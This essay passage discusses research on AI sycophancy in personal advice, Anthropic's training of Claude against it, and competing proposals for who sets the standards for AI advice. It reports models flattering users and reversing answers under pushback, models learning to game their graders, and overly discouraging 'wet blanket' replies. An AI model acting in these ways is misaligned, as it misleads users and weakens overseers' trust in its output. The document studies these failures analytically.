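The benchmark also ranks models differently than tests of factual sycophancy do. Gemini was the least sycophantic model on this benchmark, but Fanous and colleagues had found it more sycophantic than GPT-4o on mathematics and medicine. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model to keep its correct factual answers when users object will also make its advice on family quarrels fairer.

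### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Several of the same researchers then tested whether this affects the people who ask. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit's readers had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

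| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

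People preferred the endorsing replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the endorsing model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained on these ratings would be training the model to make people less willing to apologise.

The effects are hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference in people's confidence came from endorsement raising it and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment also measured people's intentions just after the chat, not whether they made peace.

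An earlier study seems to contradict the finding about trust. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 participants with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used the model and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

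The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Someone guessing the month of Napoleon's death wants to be corrected and has no use for a model that repeats the guess, while someone in a quarrel has a stake in being right. Carro also told half of each group the correct answers along the way. Among users of the agreeable version, reported trust fell significantly only in the half that was told. No one can reveal the correct answer to a quarrel in the same way, so the user isn't warned that the model may be wrong to agree.

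Carro also concedes that the agreement was highly exaggerated. Many participants noticed that something was wrong, and 38% said they would keep using language models only under different conditions, such as with ordinary ChatGPT. Other work suggests that the effect of sycophancy on trust depends on how obvious it is. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a study with 224 participants, Sun (2025) separately varied whether a model paid compliments and whether it changed its position to suit the user. Changing position reduced trust when the model was complimentary but increased it when the model was neutral. People seem to trust agreement more when it sounds impartial than when it comes with flattery. If so, removing the flattery from a sycophantic assistant could make it more persuasive.

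### Where Claude gave way

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often this happens in real use. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then identified roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It included questions such as "Should I take the job?" but not general questions about the job market.

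Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude had been willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoken frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Anthropic focused on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. They made up 12% of all guidance conversations, and 25% of those relationship conversations were sycophantic, which would be about a third of all the sycophantic ones. Typical failures were agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and helping users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. Anthropic's separate study of disempowerment had also found problems in conversations about relationships.

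The company attributed the sycophancy to pushback. Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

These figures explain little of the 16-point gap between relationship conversations and the average. If pushback raises the rate by 9 points, having it in an extra 6% of conversations would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Either pushback raises the rate much more in relationship conversations than elsewhere, or something else matters more. The user's one-sided account is a likely factor, which Anthropic also mentions. The comparison between conversations with and without pushback is also hard to interpret, because an assistant that agrees from the start gives the user nothing to push back against, and some pushback contains new facts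 that should change the advice.

### Training against Claude's constitution

Anthropic used what it had learnt to make training data for two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview:

1. It identified the ways in which users put pressure on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It built synthetic conversations about relationships around these patterns.
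3. The model in training wrote two responses to each.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well Claude had followed its constitution.

Anthropic's account stops there, but in training of this kind the better-graded response normally becomes more likely.

The synthetic conversations put Claude under pressure so that it will be sycophantic in some responses but not others, which makes for more useful comparisons than a random sample of real conversations would. A comparison between two responses teaches the model little about sycophancy unless exactly one of them is sycophantic. If a model is sycophantic 9% of the time and the two responses are independent, only about 16% of pairs will meet that condition. The share rises to about 38% if the model is sycophantic 25% of the time, and reaches its maximum of half if the model is sycophantic 50% of the time.

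The standard is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. It asks for more honesty than most people expect of each other, ruling out even white lies such as claiming to like a gift. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and both deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone and false impressions created through selective emphasis count as breaches of honesty. Claude should also consider the user's long-term wellbeing as well as what they want now, and respect "the user's right to reach their own conclusions".

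In the case of the missed dinner, the agreeing reply falls short of the honesty passages because it is more confident about the sister than one account allows. The condemning reply also fails, because Askell and Carlsmith object to moralising and condescension too. The candid reply does best. It acknowledges that it is based on one side of the story, tells the user what she could have done differently and leaves the decision to her.

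Real cases are harder to grade. In one of the document's own examples, a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight makes clear what nobody could see clearly at the time. The grader has to decide when this compassionate emphasis becomes the selective emphasis that the document forbids. Doctors wrote about ten criteria for each HealthBench conversation, whereas here a single document covers every conversation. This is much cheaper and works for any topic, but it leaves far more to the grader's judgement.

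Anthropic then ran what it calls a stress test, using real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue from partway through each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, which makes it harder to change course.

Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and less often across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages weren't clingy, but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

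Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models and it didn't train a version without the data. The improvement outside relationships could mean that the training also affected behavior on other topics, as health training did in OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits. But some other change could equally have made the new model less sycophantic everywhere. A test built from old models' failures may also miss new failures.

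The test was also narrower than the training standard, because the grader applied the constitution in training but the published result measures only sycophancy. A model that had learnt to condemn the user for missing the dinner would score as well as one that had learnt to give the candid reply. Anthropic acknowledges the gap. It lists "What is good AI guidance?" among its open questions and describes honesty and autonomy as harder to pin down than sycophancy. It has started to monitor honesty and autonomy in newer models.

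### Warmth without agreement

Training against sycophancy can make an assistant cold or argumentative, and Anthropic has seen signs of this in its models. In December 2025 it published results from a similar stress test, using older conversations that it had not selected for bad replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. A higher figure isn't always better, because some of the conversations may have needed no correction. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this could "feel excessive to the user". It had reduced the tendency in Opus, and described the results as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

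Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, shows the same tension. In its system card (a document published with a new model), Anthropic reports that it was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave "wet blanket" responses slightly more often. This is Anthropic's term for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

The trade-off may come more from the training method than from honest advice itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave some participants a reply in a warm, human-sounding tone and others a reply in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their behaviour affected both. A developer could therefore, in principle, remove the endorsement and keep the warmth.

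Sympathy and taking the user's side are harder to separate in training, because they usually appear together. If most replies that take the user's side also open with sympathy, a grader that marks down side-taking will often mark down sympathy too, and the model can learn to drop both. The reply in the sister example would then lose "It's painful when your sister won't talk to you", which would make it less comforting without making the advice more accurate.

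ELEPHANT tried to avoid this by making the target depend on the situation. It used direct preference optimisation to train Llama-3-8B on pairs of model-written replies, only one of which validated the user. The preferred reply was the validating one if people had validated the person asking, and the other one if they had not. On everyday advice, the model validated users 59 points more often than people did before training and 12 points less often than people did afterwards, so even this training overshot. The same method barely changed how often the model accepted the user's framing.

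Instructions worked less well. When the researchers told models to be less validating or less indirect "when it is appropriate to do so", the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every prompt or to almost none. To follow it well, a model must already be able to judge when sympathy is appropriate, which is most of the skill.

A developer can at least measure both kinds of failure. Anthropic does this for tone by counting wet-blanket replies. For substance, a test could include users who have been wronged and need to hear it. If someone describes a partner who reads their messages and controls their money, a carefully balanced reply would also fail to be candid, and an assistant that had learnt to doubt every one-sided account might give that reply.

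### Claude as the judge of Claude

In Anthropic's study, Claude wrote the responses, another copy of Claude graded them for training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 measured sycophancy. Self-grading may work despite the risk of bias, because the grader is outside the conversation and the user isn't arguing with it. Kim and Khashabi's experiments suggest that a model may therefore notice when the assistant in someone else's transcript gives in to the user, even if it would have given in itself.

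Favouritism is also less of a problem here because the same model wrote both responses, so a grader that preferred Claude's style of writing would give neither much advantage. That preference would distort a comparison between Claude and a rival model.

Shared blind spots are more serious, because the copy of Claude grading the reply also has only the user's side of the story. If Claude tends to accept that the sister is overreacting, the copy writing the reply may build on that assumption and the copy grading it may miss the error. Training would then leave the fault in place, and a test graded by the same family of models would not detect it. This seems most likely with framing, since most models in the ELEPHANT tests accepted the user's framing far more often than people did. A model might also learn to write whatever its grader scores highly, as the o3 experiments showed.

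Anthropic had people check a small number of the grader's decisions, using conversations that users had agreed to share. This can catch obvious mistakes, but the checkers, like the grader, read only one side of the story. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports particularly high scores for following the constitution, but these come from the company's own automated audit. Such scores measure how closely a model follows the constitution as its developer's grader applies it, not whether the constitution describes good advice.

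Evidence from outside the model family would be more convincing. Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its audit tool that anyone can use to compare models for sycophancy. A developer could also adapt ELEPHANT's paired stories by having two people write honest accounts of the same conflict and giving each account to the model in a separate conversation. Graders from another company, or experienced family mediators, could then compare the two replies. If the model told the user that her sister was overreacting and told the sister that she had every right to be furious, they could see the contradiction without deciding who was right.

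Anthropic also wants to interview people about what they did with the guidance they received. An interview with the user would show whether she apologised and whether she was glad she did. It would give only her account, so a study of whether the advice was fair would also need an interview with her sister.

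## Who decides what counts as correct

If interviews showed that one sister thought the advice was fair and the other didn't, someone would have to decide which of them was right. A company that trains on rater preference leaves such decisions to its raters, so if it trains on something else, it needs another authority to make them.

One proposal relies on facts and outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, another on norms that the people affected have agreed to, and a third on the range of views that people actually hold. They are easiest to compare on requests that ordinary users might make:

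- "Is this contract enforceable?", from a user who doesn't name a country.
- "My cousin works at the ministry. Can you help me write to him about a job there?", from a country where jobs usually go to people with connections.
- "My mother is 84 and keeps falling. Should I move her into a care home?", from a daughter.

### A floor that preferences can't lower

Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should train assistants to meet fixed minimum standards and adapt them to users only beyond that minimum. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and honesty, accuracy and lawfulness constrain how the assistant pursues it.

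A standard belongs in the floor if something other than people's preferences can settle whether a reply meets it.

| Standard | What settles it | How a developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reality | Forecasting scores and tests of calibration |
| Competence | How the advice turns out | A measure of success chosen in advance |
| Honesty | What the model itself treats as true | Whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities |
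| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone alike | Institutional measures of how predictable the rules are |

Above the floor, an assistant can adapt its presentation, such as its language, formality and date formats. It can also adapt its recommendations where people's values differ and no outside benchmark shows that one side is right, as with individualism and collectivism. It may not adapt to values that fall below the floor, for example by treating bribery as acceptable wherever it is common.

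They want this limit because popular values can do great harm. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In many places, an assistant that faithfully represented its users' values would endorse hitting children.

Their examples also show a gap in the criterion. Parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness doesn't rule out advice to do so. Accuracy and competence can rule it out, because researchers can measure the harm to children's development. Gender roles are a harder case, because Kazeev and Phan write that there is no external benchmark for them. By their own test, it should then be legitimate for an assistant to adapt to views about gender roles, yet they object to one that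 reproduces a population's misogyny. Accuracy rules out false claims about what women can do, but not the view that a wife should obey her husband. Rejecting that view requires a commitment to equality, which isn't among the four standards.

### Ratings as evidence of a standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also rejects preference as the training target and proposes norms suited to the assistant's social role instead. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can't be the ultimate measure of value. The daughter may have no settled preference about the care home until she has thought about what she owes her mother.

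A reward model scores each reply with a single number, which assumes that everything people value can be traded off at some rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this assumption for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh price against quality. But there may be no such rate for trading safety against independence.

Preferences also change. A developer can handle changes that come from learning by serving the preferences people would have if they knew more. But people also adapt to bad circumstances. If the mother has gone without help for years, she may have stopped wanting any, and more information won't show whether her old wishes or her present ones should count.

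Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers have misdescribed what raters do. OpenAI asked its contractors which reply better met criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not what they wanted for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, meaning judgements that something is a good example of what it is meant to be. For example, someone who doesn't cook can still judge that a kitchen knife is good.

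Suppose most raters prefer a response that praises a user for stopping their tablets. RLHF would then reward that praise. If ratings are only evidence about what a good assistant would say, the raters have made a mistake, and the developer can ask a clearer question or find raters who know more.

Training for correctness instead of approval also affects whose ratings should count most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count when it pools many people's choices. A Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. It ignores how much is at stake, so a rater who finds a reply demeaning has no more influence than one who finds the alternative dull. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect, and sometimes giving the strongest objector a veto.

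Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general assistant's role is to help, so its standard should be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants. It admits when a choice is hard, helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It also avoids harming other people on the user's behalf. They offer this only as a starting point, because they think everyone with a stake should negotiate the norms.

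If the parties never agree, one proposal is to ask what they would agree to if they did negotiate. Where an assistant's actions hardly affect anyone else, each group could use its own standard of correctness. The proposal's supporters concede that disagreement is more dangerous when the effects on others are serious, and they hope for at least minimal safety standards. Imagining an agreement takes much less effort than negotiating one, but it gives whoever does the imagining a good deal of power over the result.

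### Presenting several reasonable answers

Pluralist alignment treats disagreement as something an assistant should represent. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms:

- Overton pluralism: the assistant presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
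- Steerable pluralism: the assistant faithfully adopts a particular perspective, such as a religious or political one, when someone asks it to.
- Distributional pluralism: the assistant gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but works poorly for giving advice. If 70% of a country's adults would keep an ageing parent at home, an assistant that followed it would recommend this to about seven users in ten, whatever each parent needed.

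For advice, the difficulty is deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. These tests can conflict. Substantial minorities in wealthy democracies doubt that vaccines are safe, so the claim that they are dangerous might pass the popularity test but fail the evidence test. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. They also allow developers to impose restrictions from above, which need a justification other than popularity.

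Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose measuring an Overton-pluralist reply in two ways:

coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

Suppose researchers find five defensible answers to the daughter's question. A reply that presents four views, three of them on the researchers' list, has 60% coverage and 75% validity. Rewarding coverage alone would encourage a model to pad its replies with positions that nobody holds. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates that even a small model can be trained for this kind of pluralism. An earlier system needed several community-specific models and another model to summarise their views.

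A model told to answer as a member of some group may produce a stereotype, so this kind of steering needs a separate check. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the model's answers with those of real members, including on questions where the group doesn't differ from other people.

The choice of people a model is compared with can hide large errors. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size answer a question. Option A appeals to 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the model reverses the two figures. Its overall figure of 50% is right, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed on pluralism and related subjects, only 29 specified both a pluralist goal and a real population to check it against.

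### A contract with no country

The floor provides the clearest target for the contract. Kazeev and Phan want the assistant to identify the country, preferably by asking the user, or else by inferring it from the user's language, location or earlier messages. They warn against defaulting to American law. Once the assistant knows the country, the answer depends on the law and the facts, not on what the user hopes.

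A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense would also ask about the user's circumstances instead of presuming to know them. Pluralism adds little, because an assistant that listed the answers for several countries would be correctly answering several different questions, not giving competing views on one. Giving several reasonable answers is useful only where the law itself is unsettled, for example because courts have reached conflicting decisions.

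Someone still has to decide when the assistant should ask and when it should guess, because accuracy doesn't determine how much of the user's time to take up to avoid a mistake. If the user is selling a used bicycle, a guess with a short warning may serve them better than more questions. If they are selling a house, a wrong guess could be very expensive.

### A job through a cousin

In Arabic, the kind of connections the job-seeker wants to use is called *wasta*. Kazeev and Phan report that about nine in ten World Values Survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt described getting a job this way as extremely widespread or quite common. They also cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

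Kazeev and Phan consider relying on connections a rational response to bad institutions, and they don't blame people who do it. They want assistants to withhold help with nepotism because ready-made help would strengthen those institutions. This rule clearly applies if the user wants a cousin to alter an exam result. It applies much less clearly if the user wants the cousin to tell them which posts will open soon or introduce them to the head of department. Career advisers commonly recommend asking for introductions, and the line between networking and favouritism depends partly on local convention.

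A rule that stops the assistant from helping applicants use connections also hurts the user. One applicant who refuses to use connections probably loses the job and leaves the system unchanged. The public benefits only if many people refuse, so a developer who enforces the rule is asking this user to give up their chance at the job for a reform that may never happen. If competence means solving the user's problem, such rules make the assistant less useful to people who live under the worst institutions.

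If norms are negotiated, what counts as correct depends on who takes part. The user, the cousin and the ministry might all be content with the arrangement, while a better-qualified applicant without such a connection would object. Kazeev and Phan fear that people who accept corruption would negotiate norms that endorse it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly address this concern by favouring standards that no stakeholder could reasonably reject, since the other applicant is a stakeholder. But this applicant isn't in the conversation and may not even know that the post exists, so someone else has to represent their interests.

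Steerable pluralism could produce the opposite result. An assistant that faithfully adopted local custom would write the cousin a warm and effective letter. Sorensen and colleagues would let developers put some perspectives off limits, but the dispute is over whether this perspective should be one of them.

### A mother who keeps falling

Kazeev and Phan count care for ageing parents among the legitimate tradeoffs. They say that advice which ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age is incompetent, and they recommend Overton pluralism for such choices. The floor still applies to the factual parts of the answer, such as how dangerous another fall would be and what help the mother could get at home.

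But, as with the tablets, the best advice depends on which outcome counts. A grader that counted falls might score the care home higher, while one that measured the mother's control over her own day might favor help at home. Kazeev and Phan propose letting the user's goal settle this, but that is harder here because the user is the daughter and the person who would move is her mother. If the daughter's goal is to stop worrying, advice could score well even if it made her mother miserable. The floor doesn't require the developer to take the mother's wishes into account.

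Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do better on this point, because their ideal assistant considers other people as well as the user. It would ask what the mother wants and help the daughter compare the options, without claiming to know which is best. But this ideal can also excuse evasion, and Cheng and colleagues found that assistants already avoid direct guidance far more often than people do. If the mother has advanced dementia and keeps leaving the gas on, the daughter may need to hear that her mother can't safely live alone. The assistant has to judge whether the choice is really hard before it decides to stay neutral.

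Pluralism suits this request best because thoughtful people disagree about it. But a survey of adult children might produce a different list of reasonable views than a survey of people in their eighties. A developer who reported only that the assistant covered "the public's views" would have decided whose views mattered without saying so.

A test that checks only the final recommendation can also miss which values led to it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed the decision-making policies of different organisations. In one field, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the policy made similarly accurate decisions. Similarly, one assistant might recommend the care home because it is safer and another because it is cheaper. A grader would see no difference until a case arose where the safer option cost more.

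### Standards that change after training

Developers train a model on the views of a particular time, but people's views keep changing. *POW* (2025), which mapped the political positions that language models will express, notes that the Overton window moves as attitudes shift. A pluralist assistant may therefore keep presenting a range of views that has become too narrow or too wide.

Assistants might also slow the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in space. Another point, the "environment", represents the values that would serve the person best under present conditions. The environment moves, and people move towards it as they learn from experience. But the assistant forms a picture of its user from past behaviour,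 and its influence draws the user back towards that picture.

If conditions change at a steady speed, the person eventually trails behind by a constant distance:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × speed of change

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. With w at 0.05, the value the researchers normally used, the formula gives these results:

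| Assistant's influence (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | How far behind the person is, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |

An assistant does little damage if it quickly updates its picture of the user, but a persuasive assistant with an outdated picture can hold the user back considerably. In the model, flattery makes this worse because the user doesn't notice that the picture is outdated and keeps relying on the assistant.

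A fixed standard written by a company can make communities' values more alike. Suppose one community's conditions favor values at +1 on some scale, another's favor values at −1, and the company's document sits at 0. If the document influences people as strongly as their own experience does, and the communities don't influence each other, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The difference between them is halved, although neither community chose this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a document whose principles vary with context might avoid this.

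These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing real users. The model also assumes that new conditions always call for better values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and that attachment to older values could protect people while a society was eroding human rights. They propose assistants that loosen their hold on users whose values have fallen behind current conditions. To build one, a developer would need to know which values suit the present, and people disagree about that.

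Change is easier to handle in factual questions than in moral ones. If a new statute makes a contract unenforceable, the assistant's answer should change, but the standard for judging it stays the same. When the question is whether children owe their parents care at home, the standard itself may change.

### The right to set the standard

Critics of a fixed floor can argue that standards need democratic consent, and that norms people have negotiated have a legitimacy that a list written by experts lacks. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. They add that training on preferences isn't democratic either, because it reflects whichever raters the company could afford to sample. InstructGPT, for example, was trained on ratings from contractors whom the public didn't choose.

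That is a strong reply to anyone defending ordinary RLHF, but it is weaker against a real public process, because people can reasonably want a say in the rules that govern them even when the rules are good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think consent matters most when companies or governments use AI to exercise power over others. They point to projects that have trained assistants on principles gathered from the public.

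A related objection is that the floor presents Western Enlightenment values as universal. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence belongs to a tradition, but argue that the origin of a standard matters less than whether something other than preference can settle it. They also argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal.

Checking answers against an external standard works well for accuracy, since a bridge has to bear its load in every culture, but less well for honesty. For example, a family might want to keep a grandmother's diagnosis from her and ask an assistant to write her a reassuring explanation of her symptoms. A developer can check whether the explanation is false, but no benchmark can show that sparing her the truth would be wrong. People still need a moral reason to adopt a standard, even when an external check makes it measurable.

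All three proposals risk paternalism, because some users want comfort or agreement and know that they want it. The ban on beneficial lies protects these users from one kind of manipulation, but an assistant could still override them openly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and Kazeev and Phan want AI to follow the values people aspire to rather than the ones they reveal. Both positions could allow a developer to decide that it knows what users really want.

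One safeguard is to distinguish factual mistakes from informed choices. A user who stops taking their blood pressure tablets because they feel fine has misunderstood the condition, and the assistant should say so. If the user understands the risk of stroke but still prefers it to constant dizziness from the tablets, the assistant can suggest asking a doctor about a different drug, but it should not nag them by repeating the warning in every reply.

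Whichever standard is chosen, a company will probably write it down, train the model on it and grade the results. Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution and OpenAI with its Model Spec. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of the minimum standard with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes can provide the oversight. But the right to challenge a standard doesn't give people the power to decide it, and a company under commercial pressure may listen most closely to paying subscribers.

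Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if a single system served all of humanity, and they prefer many systems with different norms. Competition would give the daughter a choice of advisers, but it would not help the applicant without a cousin, because the job-seeker could switch to any assistant willing to write the letter.

Governments limit companies' power but can also misuse their own. Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant comply with laws that require it to leave something out, such as Europe's "right to be forgotten", if the company discloses the omission as far as the law allows. If a government requires an assistant to assert a falsehood and doesn't let it stay silent, no reply satisfies the floor, and the company has to obey or leave the market.

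### What users should still decide

User preferences still matter under all of these proposals. Only the daughter knows how much time and money she can spare, and whether she wants a recommendation or help thinking the problem through. Users can also choose the tone and length of a reply and which legitimate values it should give weight to, but their wishes don't change whether a contract is valid or a drug is safe.

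Training could follow the same division. Kazeev and Phan recommend training a model to meet the floor first, then adapting it to users within those limits. For instance, a developer could use user ratings only to choose among replies that had already passed checks for accuracy and honesty. In the tablets example, the checks would exclude replies that praised stopping, however popular they were. Users might then choose between a brief correction and a warmer one with more explanation.

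The developer could also replace the thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating with a question that users can answer, such as "Did this answer the question you were asking?"

But the user's goals aren't always the only ones that matter. The daughter can decide how much of her own life to rearrange, but she can't decide alone what her mother should put up with. If her mother can still make the choice, the assistant should consider the mother's wishes, even if the daughter would rate a reply higher for leaving them out.
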